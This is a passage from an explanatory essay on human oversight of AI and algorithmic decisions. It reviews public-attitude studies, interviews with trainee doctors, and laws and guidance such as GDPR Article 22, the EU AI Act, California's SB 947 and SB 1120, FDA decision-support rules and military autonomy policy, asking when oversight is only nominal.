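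Limiting the machine to advice had a larger effect. When 100 people chose who should decide about the operation, 64 chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose a doctor alone, and four chose the machine alone. This fits the view that AI should support people rather than replace them, but the experiment tested only one story, and Bigman and Gray consider it relatively inconclusive.

A higher success rate made people more willing to accept a machine's decisions only when they compared the machine directly with a doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The other 28% chose the doctor, although this would mean 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 cases. In another experiment, each participant rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the decider's success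 rate from 75% to 95% then made no significant difference to the ratings. A patient choosing between a doctor and a machine might therefore accept software that the public would object to if a newspaper reported only that a machine was making the decisions.

People can also be wary of a machine's advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments by Myers and Everett, with 2,604 participants in all. People expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, and they distrusted utilitarian advisers. They therefore seem to distrust AI advisers partly because of how they expect them to reason, and a developer could change how an AI adviser reasons.

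### Human and AI judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia likewise report that ordinary people in two experiments rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and made decisions they could interpret. In some circumstances, people rated the AI court as no less fair than a human one.

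The remaining preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether people had a chance to speak or the judge understood them. If so, a court could narrow the gap further by showing that its AI judge was accurate and had considered all the evidence. But a high success rate did not sway Bigman and Gray's participants unless they had a direct choice, so this evidence might not persuade people.

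Tasioulas argues that a sentence passed by a machine would lack reciprocity between citizens. These findings make it harder to claim that this is the public's main reason for preferring human judges. They don't refute his argument, because he could say that something valuable is missing whether or not people notice it.

### Opinion polls

Polls cover larger and more representative groups than most experiments, but their questions usually include little detail about the system. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults from 12 to 18 December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Yet 40% thought AI would reduce the number of mistakes providers make, while 27% thought it would increase them. Mistakes seem not to have been the only worry, since 57% expected AI to harm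 patients' personal relationships with their providers.

The same people responded very differently to particular uses. About 65% would want AI in their own skin cancer screening, but only 31% would want it to help decide how much pain medicine they received after surgery. The survey could therefore be accurately reported as showing that most Americans were uncomfortable with medical AI or that most wanted it, depending on which question is cited.

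In the same survey, 71% of respondents opposed using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7% were in favour. Opinion was more divided on using it to review applications, with 41% opposed, 28% in favour and most of the rest unsure. Many respondents apparently saw an important difference between sorting applicants and choosing one, although sorting can decide the outcome for most applicants. Two-thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, though people who need a job may apply anyway.

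Pew's survey of 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Majorities still wanted AI to have at least a small role in developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). "At least a small role" could mean searching a database or naming the person to arrest, so the second figure is weak evidence of how much authority people would give the software. Polls like this also don't show how much accuracy people would give up to have a person decide.

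### Choosing who gets a kidney

To find out what people want from AI besides accuracy, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans online, eight of whom they later excluded. Respondents compared three kinds of AI that they were told were equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions accurately. The other two could, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority preferred the AI with human-like reasoning for five of 16 tasks, including decisions about bail, scarce medical treatment and military targets. Respondents were least likely to care which kind they had for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

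Respondents also imagined running a hospital that, when short of staff, used AI to choose which patient would receive a kidney. Most considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter considered this very desirable. More than half rated truthful explanations, the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning, and the correction of biases they would be prone to themselves as essential or very desirable. Some of these wishes conflict, because an AI that copies an administrator's reasoning may also copy her biases.

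The descriptions probably influenced the results, because reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign" sounds less attractive than the reasoning of "a thoughtful, informed person". Many respondents who preferred human-like reasoning wrote that they wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer, although the AI with unfamiliar reasoning would have told them that too. Keswani and colleagues also asked about trust in high-stakes and low-stakes situations generally. On a scale from 0 to 5, higher stakes increased the importance of a clear explanation by 0.80 points, but increased the importance of the AI deciding as the respondent would by only 0.37.

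The survey didn't include a human decision-maker as an option, so it can't show whether people would rather have a doctor allocate the kidney. Respondents were also asked to think as administrators, and patients might answer differently. If each hospital's software copied its own administrator's choices, a patient who had waited six years could get a kidney in one city but lose it to a younger patient in another. Patients might prefer a single public rule, even one that no administrator would have chosen.

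### How much weight preferences should have

Institutions have good reason to care what people will accept. Courts depend on most people obeying their rulings without force. A patient who distrusts a clinic's software may not come back, and then the software can't help them, however accurate it is.

A person's preference counts most when it concerns their own life. In the referral clinic, a patient is entitled to ask for a doctor to decide whether she needs more tests, even if the doctor would be somewhat less accurate. But most people who answer a poll about parole will never face a parole board. If they prefer a human board that wrongly keeps more people in prison, the harm falls on the prisoners. The government has to deal with that preference, but it doesn't show that the human board is right.

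A poll that asks only whether people are comfortable with software making decisions does not distinguish between their reasons for objecting. Some may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the software makes more mistakes than a person would, and a court could answer them by publishing the software's error rates. Others may still object after seeing those figures because they want a person to answer for the decision, as do philosophers who defend a right to a human decision.

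### Trainee doctors who consult chatbots

Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors who were training in general practice in the German state of Baden-Württemberg (*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 2026). Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. They often used their own devices, and seven said their practices had no AI systems.

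The trainees typically said they formed their own view of a patient before consulting the model. Fourteen used it to suggest ideas, such as diagnoses they hadn't considered, and nine used it to check an assessment they had already made. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Fourteen insisted that the decision remained theirs.

Twelve trainees had seen the model give false or contradictory information, including invented references, but kept using it. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing its mistakes. Those participants had to choose one source for all their remaining predictions, whereas the trainees could reject one answer and still use the next. But everyone interviewed still used AI, so the interviews did not include doctors who had given up on it.

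Interviews are weak evidence of how independent these doctors are. A doctor who has accepted a wrong suggestion may not know it, and few doctors would want to tell an interviewer that they let a chatbot decide. Even so, three admitted that they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. Seven thought general practitioners were especially vulnerable because they work across so many fields, often without a colleague nearby to ask. The experiments on AI advice measured over-reliance directly, so they are better evidence of how common it is.

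Forming a view first may also protect doctors less than they expect. One trainee pointed out that a leading question tends to produce agreement. Similarly, in one trial, the AI's answers tended towards those that clinicians had typed in. Nine trainees worried that AI could create a false sense of security. Several said they could spot the model's mistakes only when they already knew enough about the subject, so checking is hardest on the questions where they most need help.

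Eleven trainees said responsibility stays with the doctor, while seven worried that using AI could make doctors feel less responsible. One would accept shared responsibility only if a manufacturer took legal liability for its system's answers.

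## Laws, regulations and military policy

Most of the trainee doctors whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed insisted that decisions about patients remained theirs. Some laws make this a duty by banning decisions made without a person, requiring competent supervisors, favouring software whose recommendations a user can check, or reserving a decision for a licensed professional. These rules achieve little if a signature satisfies them, so a good test of each is whether an institution could comply through nominal oversight alone.

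### Bans on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

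The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every refusal. European data protection authorities tried to close it with guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which say a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to close their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge or qualifications the reviewers had.

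British law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this definition, but it also replaced the general ban on such decisions with a set of conditions, including a right to contest the decision and have a person review it. After contacting more than 30 employers, the British data protection regulator concluded in March 2026 that most did not realise they were making solely automated decisions.

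The EU may loosen its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

A company can also avoid the ban by splitting a decision between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind her score, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the details were a trade secret and that the lenders made the decisions.

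The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The EU judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it did not know SCHUFA's method.

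This makes a token signature much less useful. If a bank refuses nearly everyone who scores badly, the score counts as an automated decision even if a clerk signs every refusal. By the same reasoning, the maker of the referral clinic's software might count in law as making decisions if an administrator approves each recommendation in eighteen seconds.

However, the test measures a score's influence, not the quality of the human review. Suppose clerks at one bank study the files of 100 low-scoring applicants and refuse 97 because of their debts, while clerks at another refuse 97 of 100 without opening the files. Only the second bank's oversight is nominal, but the score may count as the decision at both. A lender could also combine three scores so that no single score settles many cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders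 used the scores. In other cases, people may have to prove how much influence a score had, but the lenders hold most of the evidence.

Under the ruling, agencies can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies, but people have a right to information from the organisation that holds it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a company must explain how it used a person's data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

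### Firing and discipline in California

California has applied a similar rule to employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, said in a press release that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around."

*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. It may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and must describe the employee's own data if asked.

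Corroboration could be nominal, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker whose scanner was idle for 90 minutes while she helped an injured colleague. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner log will find the 90 minutes and confirm the recommendation, whereas asking her supervisor would reveal what happened. The law seems to accept either kind of review. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft required the reviewer to investigate independently, which would have made it harder to look only at the log.

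The law also leaves "primarily" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes, so an employer might claim that the system was only one of several influences. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This protection is valuable because employees can rarely find out how a manager reached a decision. But the condition for shifting the burden leaves out termination, although the rest of the clause mentions it, so employers may dispute whether the burden also shifts when they fire someone.

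Enforcement may also be weak. Suppose a company disciplines 1,000 employees a year, and a careful review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour. Reviewing every case properly would cost $120,000. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so fines would exceed that cost only if officials caught more than 240 nominal reviews. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal costs, which could make violations much more expensive. However, the bill versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed a provision letting workers sue for damages themselves, so workers depend largely on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

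Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to making businesses notify workers about even "the most innocuous tools". The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law protects employees whom software recommends firing, but not applicants whom software ranks too low for anyone to read their applications.

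### Competent oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) has more detailed requirements for the people who supervise "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts.

Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

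The fourth paragraph lists what the supervisor must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last column of the table gives ways an organisation might comply in name only.

| Clause | Ability the supervisor needs | Possible nominal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | A long manual that staff have no time to read |
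| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A yearly slide show about over-reliance |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A help page that defines the score |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override button, with a target that discourages using it |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button that junior staff are afraid to press |

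A fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone's arrest.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover most of what a person needs for real control. Under them, an organisation would struggle to defend giving an administrator eighteen seconds per case and no authority to disagree. But the articles regulate the conditions for oversight, not its results. A company can show that its staff attended the training and had an override button without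 showing that they would notice a wrong recommendation. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since experiments have found that even experienced professionals follow wrong advice.

The Act exempts from these duties certain systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, provided they pose no significant risk and do not profile people. This saves work for a court that uses software to sort documents by date. It also gives companies a reason to describe a product as preparation for a decision when, in practice, its output determines the outcome of most cases.

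These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the uses listed above and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Because regulators have not yet enforced the duties, it is unclear whether they will accept a manual and a training certificate as effective oversight.

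### Medical software that doctors can check

American law gives software makers an incentive to leave room for a doctor's judgement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Under a 2016 law, decision support software doesn't count as a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
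2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the previous version, from 2022, thought it added conditions not in the law and discouraged innovation. The 2022 version normally treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single recommendation, as a device. In the current version, of 29 January 2026, the FDA still says that a specific diagnosis or instruction fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically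 appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

One of the FDA's examples resembles the referral clinic's case. A program may use a patient's history and symptoms to recommend either conservative treatment or a spine specialist for chronic back pain, if a professional reviews the recommendation. The clinic's software could probably reach the market in the same way if it used only accepted medical information. Transpara, the program in the Swedish screening trial, could not, because it analyses images.

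The FDA excludes urgent decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. It treats software that predicts heart trouble over the long term much more leniently than software that predicts it in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert would probably be excluded for the same reason. The FDA explains that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and can also make people overlook a problem because the system gave no warning.

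The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and the data and methods behind it. They should also report how well the software performed in clinical studies and identify groups of patients for whom its accuracy varies or is unknown. For each patient, the software should show which data are missing or unusual. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. With this information, a doctor treating a nine-year-old could see, for example, that the developer had tested the software only on adults.

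However, the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, not what they actually do with it. A product may be lawful even if a doctor reads only the word "refer" and not the grounds for the recommendation. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review those grounds, but it does not require a trial showing that users catch errors.

The doctor's review partly takes the place of the regulator's. Suppose the software gives wrong advice about 100 of 1,000 patients and doctors catch 40 of those mistakes. The other 60 affect patients' care, although no regulator has examined the software. But if every program that lists treatment options needed approval, useful tools would arrive later or not at all. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the exemption from approval but require developers to show that doctors using the software catch a good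 share of its mistakes.

Language models make the criterion harder to apply. A chatbot can cite a treatment guideline, which the doctor can compare with her patient's case. But its written reasons may leave out part of what led to its recommendation, so even if the doctor can check whether the recommendation is sound, she can't be sure she has seen its whole basis.

### Insurance denials and the doctor's signature

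Some laws reserve a decision for a particular profession. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the relevant clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

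The law does not stop software from approving care without a doctor's review. This makes sense if a wrongful denial is usually worse for the patient than a needless approval. The same reasoning would also support letting doctors add referrals freely but requiring stronger evidence before they cancel one.

Reports and lawsuits about insurers had raised concerns before the law passed. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged requests in which the diagnosis did not match Cigna's list of acceptable treatments, and doctors could reject them in batches. Patients sued. Cigna replied that the system did not use AI, applied mostly to cheap, common procedures, and checked bills only after patients had received care.

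Licensed doctors were already signing Cigna's denials, so a law that required only a doctor's decision would have changed little. SB 1120 also requires the professional to consider the patient's own records, which is impossible in 1.2 seconds, and it lets regulators inspect the software. An insurer could still comply in name only if its doctors spent thirty seconds on each file and knew that their employer expected them to agree with the software. Regulators could look for this by checking how long reviews take and asking independent doctors to repeat a random sample.

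A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, claiming it used the program to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. In 2025 a federal judge let their claims for breach of contract continue but dismissed most of the others. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and that the company bases coverage decisions on the terms of the insurance plan and official criteria. The court has not decided whether the families' claims are true.

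The plaintiffs claim that the program has an error rate of 90%, because patients win about nine in ten appeals against these denials. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so their success rate is weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. An insurer also can't treat the lack of an appeal as evidence that a denial was correct, because many patients are too ill or too confused by the process to appeal.

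Another allegation, if true, is stronger evidence that oversight was nominal. STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions. If the average prediction was 17 days, staff could depart from it by only about four hours. An employee might have full formal authority to override the program but risk her job by using it.

SB 1120 would probably not have helped these patients. They had private plans under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, and federal law overrides most state rules for such plans. The agency that runs Medicare told insurers in 2024 that a program's prediction can't by itself justify ending a patient's care.

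California has since extended this approach to health care. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) describes a third law that stops lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI. Both laws leave much open to interpretation, because a professional can formally make the decision while accepting almost everything the software produces.

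### Guidance for judges

The principle is especially clear in guidance for courts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that humans must make the final decision. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Interim guidance for American federal courts from July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.

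In 2023 a judge in Colombia consulted ChatGPT while ruling that an autistic child should not have to pay fees for his treatment. The country's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. Whether the judge decided first is a sensible test, and it resembles the proposal that judges form their own view before comparing it with the software's. But in most cases only the judge knows whether that happened.

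Personal responsibility hasn't prevented people from approving AI-assisted work without properly checking it either. In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to help draft rulings. The judges had published the rulings with serious errors and later withdrawn them. One judge blamed an intern and the other a law clerk. Lawyers discovered the problems because the rulings contained false quotations and other checkable mistakes. A weak argument in fluent prose would have been harder to detect. Appeals and published reasons still matter because they let other people examine a ruling, however the judge reached it.

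### Human judgement and weapons

Military decisions raise the same problem, with less time and far higher stakes. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

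The directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement does not mean that a person must approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, what kinds of target it may attack, and for how long. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no minimum, so an outsider would find it difficult to show that the department had broken the rule. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use.

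This flexibility exists because a ship under attack by many missiles may have seconds to respond, and a crew that had to approve every shot might die. Required human approval could also be nominal when time is short. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that their system had identified as a hostile missile. They fired, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado. The FDA would not rely on a doctor's independent review under such time pressure.

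Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for stricter limits, including bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and on those designed to attack people. It would allow others only where civilians are absent, with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. The organisation is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Limits on area and duration are easier to check than "appropriate" judgement because they can be stated exactly, for example as one square kilometre and one hour.

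Rules on autonomous weapons can also fail to cover software that only recommends targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, people approved every attack, but in many cases the software had in effect chosen whom to kill. A treaty that covered only weapons that fire without human approval would not apply to such a system.

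### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

After meeting in Peru in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It covers the decision but not the warnings and analysis behind it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack might keep formal control but have no independent way to judge the warning.

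In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The case shows what real control could look like, since Petrov, unlike many supervisors, had a reason for doubt that did not come from the system. We can't infer from one success how often people would recognise false alarms. Petrov also passed his judgement to his superiors rather than making the final decision on retaliation, so human review at an earlier stage can matter as much as control of the last step.

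No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where countries decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The negotiators are due to report to a conference in November 2026. Their drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that countries with very different policies can accept because each can interpret it in its own way.

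### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that many of these rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two main problems. First, people can't reliably do what the policies require, such as recognising an algorithm's mistakes. Second, as a result, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

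Suppose a city wants to use a risk score that often misjudges young defendants. The city council might reject the score if no human were in charge, but approve it if the city promised that judges would make the final decisions, even though the judges would see no information that would expose the mistakes. The oversight rule would then increase the number of people at risk.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. This process might have exposed the weak human checks in the Dutch benefits system, and public review might have revealed the legal doubts about Robodebt before the first demands went out.

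*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for people besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A judge who rarely spots a mistake in a risk score could still explain a sentence to the defendant. Such roles may justify involving a person, but they don't justify a policy that lawmakers adopted because they expected the judge to catch mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* argues that laws should specify the person's role and provide what it requires. For example, officials need time with the people affected if their job is to explain decisions, and independent information if it is to find errors.

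Another reply is that oversight sometimes works. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, who had their own information about each family, were less likely to follow miscalculated scores. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Green could accept both points, because he proposes that agencies show that these conditions exist in their own offices. The Allegheny findings weaken his claim that people can't perform oversight, but they support his demand that agencies provide this evidence.

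Critics can also object that Green's burden of proof favours existing methods. If a new system would wrongly detain fewer people than judges do, each year of delay causes avoidable harm. The agency should therefore compare its proposal with what officials do now, perhaps through a small trial that avoids exposing everyone to the risk. Another weakness of public review is that a majority may approve a system whose mistakes fall mostly on a minority.

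The proposal is easiest to apply where someone can establish the right answer. An agency could test its reviewers on past cases with some wrong recommendations inserted, much as airports test their staff by projecting images of weapons onto baggage scans. Suppose reviewers see 2,000 cases, of which 100 contain a wrong recommendation. They catch 30 of these but also overturn 38 (2%) of the 1,900 correct ones. Their review adds eight errors overall, even though they disagreed with the software 68 times and might look like active supervisors. A law could require such a test before an agency starts using a system and again after each major upgrade.

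No such test exists for a criminal sentence or for a patient's choice between treatment and its side effects, because there is no agreed right answer to measure mistakes against. Regulators could still check whether the decision-maker examined information beyond the software's output, gave reasons specific to the case, and was free to disagree without penalty. An institution could fake some of this, especially now that a language model can write case-specific reasons in seconds. Inspectors would have to interview reviewers about a random sample of their cases to see whether they can defend their decisions without the screen in front of them.
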